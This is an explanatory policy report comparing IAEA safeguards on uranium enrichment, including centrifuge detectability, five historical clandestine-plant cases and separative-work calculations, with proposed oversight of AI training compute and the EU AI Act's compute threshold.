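# Where the comparison between uranium enrichment and AI compute oversight breaks down

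## Enriching uranium, training AI models and the comparison between them

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, have monitored enrichment for decades. Some researchers and heads of AI companies now want similar oversight for artificial intelligence. Governments would monitor AI by tracking the computing hardware, or *compute*, that developers need to build it.

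The comparison is attractive because enriching uranium and training an AI model are both hard industrial processes. Many countries mine uranium, and anyone can collect text from the internet, but turning either into something powerful takes specialised machines, a lot of money and a long time.

### Enrichment and safeguards

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.71 percent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory manual for new IAEA inspectors. Uranium-235 is the isotope that matters for reactors and bombs. Most power reactors need fuel that is 2 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium above the natural level but below 20 percent is called low-enriched, and uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched. Bomb designers generally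 want about 90 percent.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the usual ways of purifying a substance do not work on them. Enrichment plants instead use the small difference in their weight. Operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at fairly low temperatures, and feed it into a gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, and a circulating flow inside the cylinder carries slightly enriched gas to one end and slightly depleted gas to the other. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps the gas through porous barriers. It separates much less at each pass and needs far more power, and the switch to centrifuges made enrichment plants much harder to notice from outside.

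Even a centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly in one pass. In Whitaker's worked example, a machine takes in natural uranium at 0.71 percent and puts out one stream at 0.87 percent and another at 0.58 percent. The ratio of these two concentrations, about 1.5 here, is the *separation factor*. To enrich the uranium further, engineers connect groups of machines, called stages, in series. Each stage sends its enriched stream to the next stage and its depleted stream back to the previous one. In the example, eleven stages enrich the uranium to 2.87 percent. Gaseous diffusion, which has a separation factor of only about 1.004, takes hundreds of stages to reach the same level.

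Machines also run side by side within each stage, because a single centrifuge handles less than 2 kg of uranium a day. To produce 80 kg a day, the top stage alone must take in 177 kg, which requires about a hundred centrifuges. The whole arrangement is called a *cascade*. A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium if more stages are added or its product is fed back in. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

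The standard measure of enrichment effort is the *separative work unit* (SWU). Engineers calculate it from the amounts and concentrations of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, so it doesn't depend on the type of machine, and it is not a unit of energy. Whitaker's rules of thumb are about 4 SWU to produce a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 percent from 6 kg of natural uranium, and about 200 SWU to produce a kilogram enriched to 90 percent from 200 kg. For any one design of centrifuge, the number of machines is proportional to the separative work the plant can do in a year. An inspector who knows the number and type of centrifuges in a plant therefore knows roughly how fast it could make material for a bomb.

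IAEA *safeguards* are checks meant to show that a state is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then audit each plant's books against the state's reports, verify the stocks, take environmental samples, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. Most of this work relies on material accountancy, which checks that inputs, outputs and stocks balance. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, so they can also look for undeclared facilities. The formal objective, which the IAEA Bulletin quotes from the agreements, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, a goal it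 restated in a report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). Safeguards are meant to raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act, and to deter states from cheating by making them expect this, but they do not physically prevent diversion. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

### Training and compute oversight

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training means finding good values for these weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights. Software then runs a piece of data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

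*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms (the methods and code) and compute. The compute comes from specialised chips, often thousands in one data centre, linked by a fast network. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such a chip, and a model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP in its training run. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

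After the main run, developers usually refine the model with smaller rounds of training before deploying it. Running a finished model is called *inference*. One copy needs far less computing power than the training did, though a company serving many customers runs many copies at once. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable chips can also run the model.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI industry's supply chain, describes it as a production line. Minerals and electricity go into chips, chips provide compute, compute is combined with data and algorithms to train a model, and the model plus more compute becomes a service. The study's main finding is that fewer suppliers dominate each step closer to the raw inputs, which is directly relevant to where a regulator might want to intervene.

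Compute oversight would rely on AI training's dependence on chips. In Belfield's scheme, developers notify the government before a very large training run, and owners of big data centres report how their chips are being used. Auditors check these reports, perhaps by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with an unreported training run would be slow to reply. A registry tracks each advanced chip by a unique number, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA checks the national systems. Regulators decide which training runs to oversee using a *compute threshold*, which Belfield put at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. They use computation because it can be counted in advance, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only once it exists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) would add limits on inference and checks on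 who rents computing power through the cloud.

The size at which a chip cluster should come under oversight is an open question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far less than a frontier data centre. Nuclear safeguards are already in operation, while most of compute oversight is still a proposal. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal depends on AI progress continuing to require more compute, concentrated in a few large sites. Better algorithms, or training that developers can spread over many sites, would make the scheme "much less motivating".

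### Two ways of drawing the comparison

The first appendix to the paper by Sastry and colleagues gives the fullest short statement of the analogy. For uranium, miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into low or highly enriched uranium. For AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model either below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, and could potentially be monitored. Both end products have safe and harmful uses.

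Nuclear control consists largely of recording who made the material, where it went and what became of it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep similar records on chips, using serial numbers, protection against tampering, and inspections. Chips might even be easier to control, because some steps in making AI chips are handled by a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Sastry and colleagues also give the nuclear system some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism. Giving it only partial credit seems right, since we can't know how the last eighty years would have gone without inspectors.

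They also list limits to the comparison. Much of what nuclear inspectors do relies on the radiation and chemistry of uranium, but chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with a radiation detector. Enriched uranium has a much narrower range of uses than a capable model. Nuclear institutions developed piecemeal, mostly after crises. The largest difference they identify is that someone who downloads a model's published weights avoids the expense of training it, whereas knowing how a nuclear weapon works has seldom been enough to build one.

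Sastry and colleagues concede the most important flaw in the structure of the comparison in a footnote: chips are where the process happens, and data is the material that goes through it. An AI chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

Many policy proposals nevertheless treat chips as the uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". This does not quite match the appendix either, where chips correspond to yellowcake, the material that goes into enrichment, and the model corresponds to enriched uranium.

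Sastry and colleagues apply the footnote's correction only to chips and data centres, but it extends naturally. If chips correspond to centrifuges, then their computation, measured in FLOP, corresponds to separative work, and the trained model weights correspond to enriched uranium.

| Nuclear side | Chips stand for uranium | Chips stand for centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed into the plant | AI chips | Training data |
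| Centrifuge | No counterpart | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Data centre |
| Separative work (SWU) | No counterpart | Training compute (FLOP) |
| Enriched uranium | The trained model or, in some versions, the chips | Weights |

From here on, this report compares chips to centrifuges rather than to uranium. This fits the physics better, because enrichment changes uranium, whereas a chip is the same after a training run and can be used for another, just as a centrifuge can be reused. It also keeps the machines, the work they do and the product separate, as nuclear controls do. A complete register of chips would resemble a complete register of centrifuges. An inspector could use it to work out how much a country *could* make, but not what it has made, so it would not do for AI what material accountancy does for enrichment.

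Comparing chips to uranium still has some merit, because chips are scarce, solid and countable, and they are what a government can seize or refuse to sell. Comparing chips to centrifuges also has weaknesses. A centrifuge does one job, but an AI chip can train a model, run one, or do unrelated scientific computing. Data is a poor stand-in for natural uranium, since training does not use it up. Enrichment also has no equivalent of inference, in which the finished model runs on the same kind of machine that trained it.

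### What earlier comparisons found

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists similarities and differences from the inspector's point of view. The first of six similarities is that the equipment has legitimate uses, so a treaty cannot simply ban possession and inspectors have to catch misuse. The equipment also involves secrets, even when its owner obeys the rules. Controls have to bind companies as well as governments. A treaty might have two parties or many. A state might want to cheat enough to put serious resources into hiding it, so the checks must be robust. Finally, verified accounts help in both cases, and Baker pairs accounts of uranium with accounts of high-end chips, again treating chips as the counterpart of uranium.

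Almost all of this would be just as true of a chemical plant. Baker's four differences come closer to what is special about enrichment:

- Governments negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the weapons do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote.
- Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium shed distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away. AI has no obvious equivalent.
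- Inspectors of AI may have to detect a violation from limited access to code, hardware or models, a task that nuclear inspectors never faced.
- The supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out.

Baker leaves open how demanding AI inspections would be and whether that burden would be acceptable. It is also unclear whether inspectors could do the job without learning valuable secrets, as nuclear inspectors mostly manage to. Baker is still cautiously hopeful about treaties, provided the technical preparation starts early.

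Other writers disagree most sharply about supply. Baker, like Sastry and colleagues, sees concentrated supply as an advantage for anyone trying to control AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no input that governments can deny to others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. It says that chips come closest, but that smugglers move them and the dominance of a few firms will not last. Part of this dispute comes from which part of the enrichment process chips are compared to. Enriched uranium is scarce because enriching is hard, not because ore is scarce, so the fair comparison is between obtaining chips and obtaining centrifuges. Centrifuges leaked too. Wood and colleagues recount how the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied designs while working for the European enrichment firm Urenco,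 and how Iran and Libya later bought from him. The commentary's other objections, about copying and the gradual growth of AI's usefulness, do not depend on this comparison and are harder to answer.

Despite these mismatches, people still look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so in four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. It finds that researchers often use this history for purposes other than finding a template to copy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states more exactly. Others look for warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve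 American dominance, and several of the reviewed works treat this as a caution against AI schemes that lock in one country's lead. Others cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that serious people once discussed such ideas, which makes it easier to discuss them now.

None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Hatz goes further and argues that even a failed match is useful, because if a policy worked for uranium thanks to some property that AI lacks, anyone proposing the same policy for AI learns what is missing. This argument is persuasive within its limits. But Hatz included only works that set out to find nuclear lessons and make recommendations from them, so the review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often the lessons are sound. Judging their soundness requires examining the claimed mismatches one at a time, and three of them concern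 the basic way safeguards work.

One difference concerns quantity. The IAEA can organise its work around 25 kg of uranium-235 because a bomb needs a certain amount of material. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no such threshold and that its value rises gradually with performance. The difference in units adds to the problem. For a given share of uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 200 SWU on any machine, because engineers calculate SWU from the enrichment achieved. FLOP count the operations carried out, so a developer with a better training method can reach the same ability with fewer.

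An inspector can weigh a cylinder of enriched uranium years after it was produced, but a training run leaves no stockpile of FLOP to measure. Only the chips, the weights and whatever records the developer kept remain.

The last claimed difference is that model weights can be copied. A kilogram of uranium is in one place at a time, so stealing it leaves a shortfall in the records that an inspector has a chance to notice. Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original where it was, so an inventory of the owner's files would show nothing missing.

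## How enrichment plants became hard to detect

Material accountancy can reveal missing uranium only at a plant that inspectors know about. This mattered little in the early decades of the nuclear age, because enrichment plants were among the largest industrial buildings a country could have. The gas centrifuge then removed most of what made these plants noticeable. People who expect AI training to become harder to monitor cite this change as a precedent, so it matters which traces disappeared and how outsiders still learned of hidden plants.

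### Diffusion plants

The first big diffusion plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was a U-shaped building full of pumps and converters. Krass (1983) recounts in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that by June 1944 American engineers had finished over a third of it, at a cost of $281 million, before anyone had worked out how to make a suitable barrier. The head of the wartime bomb project had already dropped the centrifuge because the machines kept breaking down, according to a history by the National Security Archive. After the war Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China all chose diffusion for their first plants because they knew it worked, even though it was inefficient and very expensive.

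A diffusion plant is large because each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004. That ratio is about 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 in uranium enriched to 90 percent, so the plant has to raise it about 1,250-fold. This takes nearly 1,800 stages even at 1.004 per stage, and more if the plant draws off product as it runs. The compressors that drive the gas through these stages use about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, according to Wood and colleagues, and almost all of that becomes heat.

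Foreign governments could therefore spot such a plant in several ways. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists its enormous size, power demand and heat output. Aerial photographs could show whether a diffusion plant was running and roughly how hard, and electricity records could help check its owner's production claims. American analysts working from little more than photographs identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first nuclear test, although they underestimated its capacity.

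### Centrifuge plants

A centrifuge has a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so the same 1,250-fold increase takes between 18 and 39 stages. Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 stages for a first-generation machine. The rotor spins in a vacuum on bearings with very little friction, so it needs little power.

A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a restaurant kitchen or canteen. Wood and colleagues conclude that infrared imaging cannot pick it out. Estimates of power use per square metre vary more than tenfold. The National Academies describe a plant with 10,000 centrifuges that draws 300 kilowatts over 10,000 square metres of floor, or 30 watts per square metre. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) assumes 1,000 Pakistani P-2 machines drawing 200 kilowatts in 500 square metres, or 400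 watts per square metre. Some of the variation must come from differences in the machines and in how closely the operator packs them. Even the highest estimate is 25 times lower than the figure for diffusion.

The power supply stops being a clue for the same reason. The National Academies' plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for ten bombs a year with the electricity supply of a large commercial building. A reactor that made enough plutonium for ten bombs a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city.

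An observer also learns little from a building's size. According to Habib, a building of 500 square metres, not much more than a basketball court, would hold enough machines to produce 25 kg a year of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Such a building can look like any other workshop. Once analysts know where a plant is, satellite images are still useful: Habib notes that one-metre-resolution images of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta show the production areas clearly enough to estimate its output. But analysts could not have found an unknown 500-square-metre plant by searching a whole country.

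The last of the old clues was escaping gas. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so when one leaks, air goes in and hardly any uranium comes out. The National Academies cite an IAEA expert group that in 1999 estimated the losses from a plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year at between 0.01 and 1 gram a year. The group then considered a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. Even at the upper estimate, the stations could have detected such a plant in only a tiny fraction of a region of a million square kilometres. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel release krypton-85, which is very hard to trap, and the same stations could have detected that gas from more than 100 km away. Uranium hexafluoride also soon turns into compounds that occur naturally, so only particles with an unnatural share of uranium-235 reveal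 an enrichment plant.

Researchers have looked for other ways to detect enrichment plants. Habib studied the magnetic field produced by the alternating current in centrifuge motors, testing a simple model on a small fan motor before applying it to a plant of 1,000 machines. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, and natural radio noise, mostly from lightning, masks it beyond 1 to 2 km. Ten times as many centrifuges would extend the detection range by only about half. A 10 mm aluminium casing around each motor would cut the range to 150 m or less.

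A more promising idea is to look for earlier stages of production. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008) proposed searching for the plants that make uranium hexafluoride, since particles from these may be easier to detect than anything a centrifuge hall releases. Wood and colleagues proposed safeguarding natural uranium hexafluoride from the point of production, which would make it harder to supply a secret plant. The ten-bomb programme in the National Academies' example needs 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and satellites can easily identify the mines. None of this had become a working system when *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reviewed the field. It attributed this to high costs, limited detectors and the ease of countermeasures, and concluded that in the long run verification would have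 to rely on something other than environmental sensing.

Firms and governments developed centrifuges commercially to make cheaper fuel, rarely to hide enrichment. Centrifuges use little power, which made them both cheap to run and harder to detect. Krass noted this connection in 1983 and expected any process with the same commercial advantages to spread. American officials had become aware of the danger in 1959 and 1960, according to the National Security Archive. But centrifuges replaced diffusion slowly. France chose diffusion for a large new plant as late as 1973, and two diffusion plants were still running in 2008. For much of that time, Wood and colleagues write, the weak safeguards at centrifuge plants attracted little notice because only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology. It later spread to other states, partly through A. Q. Khan's sales, and *The Nonproliferation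 Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge unaided.

### How five secret efforts came to light

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material but missed a weapons programme partly housed on the same site. Iraq's main enrichment effort used calutrons, electromagnetic machines from the Manhattan Project that Krass had described as no longer viable. A calutron plant at Tarmiya had started up by 1990. Iraq also began work on centrifuges in the summer of 1987 and, with help from several German engineers, tested one just before the war of January 1991.

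All this came to light because Iraq lost the war. The terms that ended the war let inspectors examine any suspected site, a defector described the calutrons, and laboratory analysis of samples helped to disprove Iraq's cover stories. Iraq is a poor example of how easily a state can hide a centrifuge programme, although it is often cited as proof. The plant that outsiders failed to recognise used calutrons, which lose far more uranium to their surroundings than centrifuges do. Outsiders missed it largely because they did not expect anyone to use calutrons again.

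Natanz, in Iran, fits the argument better. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants there. The programme was by then more than 15 years old, since Iran had received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987. But the plants were unfinished, and Iran did not run a complete cascade of 164 machines until April 2006. The discovery therefore came very late in the programme, but several years before the site could produce much enriched uranium.

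Iran could build Natanz quietly without breaching its obligations, because the rule that applied to it normally required a state to submit a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran's breach was its failure to report earlier enrichment experiments. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad, but they could collect this evidence only because someone had already told them where to go.

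The next Iranian plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. American officials said their intelligence services had been following the site for years, and Iran is usually thought to have sent the letter because it had realised this. The plant was still under construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and began enriching uranium more than two years later. Fordow is probably the best intelligence result in this record. It also shows that a government may find a plant long before the public hears of it.

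Detection went worse in North Korea. Reports in 2002 described a centrifuge programme there, and American officials later found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but in 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of an enrichment plant had yet emerged. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges to a visiting American group that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The officials said it was already operating, but the visitors could not confirm this. The hall was at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country, in a building that inspectors had known as a fuel factory until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Fitting out a hall of that size in about nineteen months would be very fast for a first attempt, so many analysts suspect that North Korea had already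 built and tested centrifuges somewhere else.

The most recent case is the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant in Iran. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote on 12 June 2025 that it "intends to establish a new enrichment facility" at a nuclear fuel company's site in Isfahan, and that inspectors could examine the design documents there. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day.

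They have not seen the plant since. The IAEA asked again for access in February 2026 and offered to examine the design documents in Tehran if visiting the site was a problem, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and gave no access. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the planned facility inside a tunnel complex in the mountains near Isfahan, and diplomats have told reporters the same. In November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Murphy's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Agency analysts had seen regular vehicle traffic at the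 tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but the tunnels also held enriched uranium from other plants, and the images could not show what was inside.

Iran reported the Isfahan facility, so it is not undeclared in the ordinary sense. Nobody outside Iran can say how far construction had got when the letter arrived, or whether any centrifuges are in place. Better sensors would do little to solve this, because the problem is lack of access.

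The National Academies judged in 2005 that the American record was good, writing that in every known case US intelligence had learned of the weapons effort fairly early and had identified the key production sites before they made much material. This is true of Iraq largely because war interrupted the programme. The judgment also predates the North Korean hall, which no government had publicly identified when the visitors walked in. A list of known cases leaves out any plant that nobody has found, so the five cases here can show how concealment fails but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

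### The Additional Protocol

Acton writes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that for decades safeguards meant little more than material accountancy. Inspectors did this reasonably well in Iraq, but Iraq's list of material and sites was incomplete, and inspectors had no routine powers and little encouragement to look for what was missing.

The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997 to deal with this. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of important centrifuge parts. Inspectors may ask to visit places that are not on the old list. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice and their reasons, and once there they can take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine shipping records. According to the National Academies, environmental sampling, done by wiping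 a building's walls and equipment with filter paper, will most likely reveal any significant enrichment plant that has operated there.

The agency also changed its rule on new plants and now requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build one. This closes the gap that had let Iran build Natanz without declaring it. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003, later disowned it, and has not applied it since February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not follow the rule.

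It is hard to tell how well the Protocol works, because none of the five efforts came to light in a state that was applying it at the time. It did not exist when Iraq was building its calutrons, and Iran had not signed it in 2002. Iran applied it provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, had stopped by the time Fordow became public, and was again not applying it when it announced the Isfahan plant. North Korea had left the system. The Protocol may have deterred cheating in the states that accept it, or states that mean to cheat may stay out or leave.

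The Protocol is also limited in practice because inspectors must name a place before they can ask to visit it, and wide-area sampling cannot identify one at a reasonable cost. The first suspicion therefore usually has to come from another source, and inspectors can then use the Protocol to confirm or dismiss it.

### Laser enrichment

Lasers may make enrichment plants even harder to detect. A precisely tuned laser can excite molecules or atoms containing uranium-235 and leave the others alone, so in principle one pass separates far more than a centrifuge does. Krass estimated in 1983 that a laser plant able to supply several bombs a year could fit in a small warehouse, and warned that its owner might keep it secret for a long time. Krass also observed that the processes that separate the most in one pass were the hardest to build, and this has held up well. The enrichment company USEC abandoned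 the American laser programme in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian process, Silex, in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi obtained an American licence for a commercial plant in 2012 but never built it. Global Laser Enrichment, which now holds the rights, applied in 2025 for a licence to build in Kentucky and had no commercial plant running in 2026.

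It is disputed whether a hidden laser enrichment plant would be harder to find than a hidden centrifuge plant. General Electric's venture advertised its laser process as smaller and said it used less power. Acton thinks it is unclear whether this would also make a secret plant harder to detect, partly because the relevant details are classified, and criticises the US government for never attempting a proper assessment. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process was the company's own, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. Differences in heat and building size probably matter little, since satellites already cannot find a small centrifuge plant. Differences in purchasing could matter more, because a laser plant needs specialised optical equipment instead of thousands of rotors, and export officials would have to watch for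 different goods.

### What the precedent predicts

One lesson usually drawn from this history is that facilities can become undetectable as their technology improves. The testable version of this claim is that the smallest plant that matters can become smaller than the smallest plant outsiders can detect. This is true for uranium. By Habib's figures, a plant that enriches enough for one bomb a year needs about 200 kilowatts and 500 square metres, which is too small for satellites to recognise. Anyone applying the lesson to AI needs to know the size of the smallest cluster of chips that could train a dangerous model and the size of the smallest cluster an outsider would notice. Efficiency gains alone don't show that AI sites will become undetectable. Enrichment plants could shrink because the machines improved while the amount of uranium in a bomb stayed roughly the same. If AI developers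 use their gains to build more capable models, their sites may not shrink at all.

People also conclude that inspecting declared sites is not enough. If they are right, serious violations should happen at sites missing from the inspectors' list, as they did in Iraq, at Fordow, in North Korea and, with the qualification about reporting dates, at Natanz. This expectation would be wrong for a technology if violators had no realistic way to equip a second site, for instance because a register already covered every suitable machine. The danger would then be misuse of the declared machines, and inspectors would do better to concentrate on those.

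The last of the usual lessons, that intelligence and procurement trails replace remote sensing, is only partly right. So far as is publicly known, neither air sampling networks nor untargeted satellite searches supplied the first lead in any of the five cases. An opposition group exposed Natanz, and intelligence services found Fordow. But North Korea chose to show its plant, Iran announced the one at Isfahan, and Iraq was opened to inspection only after a war. Purchases helped investigators reconstruct several of these programmes, but in the public accounts they did not reveal any of the five sites. "Replace" is also too strong, because remote sensing was never the only means of detection. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, a study of Soviet efforts to hide the nuclear programme between 1945 and 1970, describes an American effort that combined covert operations, published material and technical collection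 even in the era of giant diffusion plants.

Intelligence of this kind depends on how many people know the secret. South Africa's bomb programme employed about 1,000 people in all, though never more than 300 at once, and thousands more worked in the mines and enrichment plants that supplied it. The National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a completely hidden programme, and any of them might talk. The lesson should apply to another technology only if a hidden project would also need hundreds of people, or suppliers who could tell what they were selling.

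## A bomb's worth of uranium and a threshold for training compute

A small hidden plant matters only if it can make enough uranium for a bomb, and the IAEA uses a figure called the significant quantity to define how much is enough. Similarly, lawmakers who regulate AI cannot examine every model, so several have chosen a compute threshold to decide which ones deserve attention. The compute threshold may become outdated sooner, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while the IAEA has used the same figure for uranium since 1980.

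### The significant quantity and the work behind it

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could build a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in processing. The agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

The 25 kg figure for uranium-235 applies only to highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon. The IAEA also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, and 3 to 12 months to do the same with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use both the amount and the time to plan how often to visit a site.

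To work out how much enrichment a significant quantity takes, engineers use a *value function*, which gives a number for uranium with any share *x* of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either one. Separative work is the total value of the uranium leaving the plant minus the value of the uranium that entered it:

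SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235.

A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Suppose the plant takes in natural uranium at 0.711 percent uranium-235 and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs 6,062 kg of feed and produces 6,035 kg of waste. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass in kilograms, then subtracting the feed's result from the sum of the other two, gives about 5,360 SWU.

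If the operator stops at 5 percent, roughly the level of power-reactor fuel, making enough material for one significant quantity takes about 4,160 SWU. Enriching it further to 90 percent takes only another 1,200 SWU, if the waste from this last step is no poorer in uranium-235 than natural uranium. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) gives the same figures, rounded to 4,200 and 1,200 for a total of 5,400, but misprints the unit as tonnes of SWU.

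So 78 percent of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 5 percent, the level suitable for a power station. The same method gives 92 percent of the work at 20 percent enrichment and 98 percent at 60 percent. The early stages take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 5 percent contains 19.

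The operator can use less natural uranium by doing more enrichment work. Leaving only 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the waste raises the work to about 6,300 SWU and cuts the natural uranium needed from 6.1 to 4.9 tonnes. Better centrifuges don't change either amount.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the total computation used to train a general-purpose model. If a model exceeds it, regulators presume that the model has "high impact capabilities", and it then counts as posing *systemic risk* (European Commission, *Article 51*, as amended to 27 July 2026). Its provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

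Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that keeping a model inside the company may not exempt it from them.

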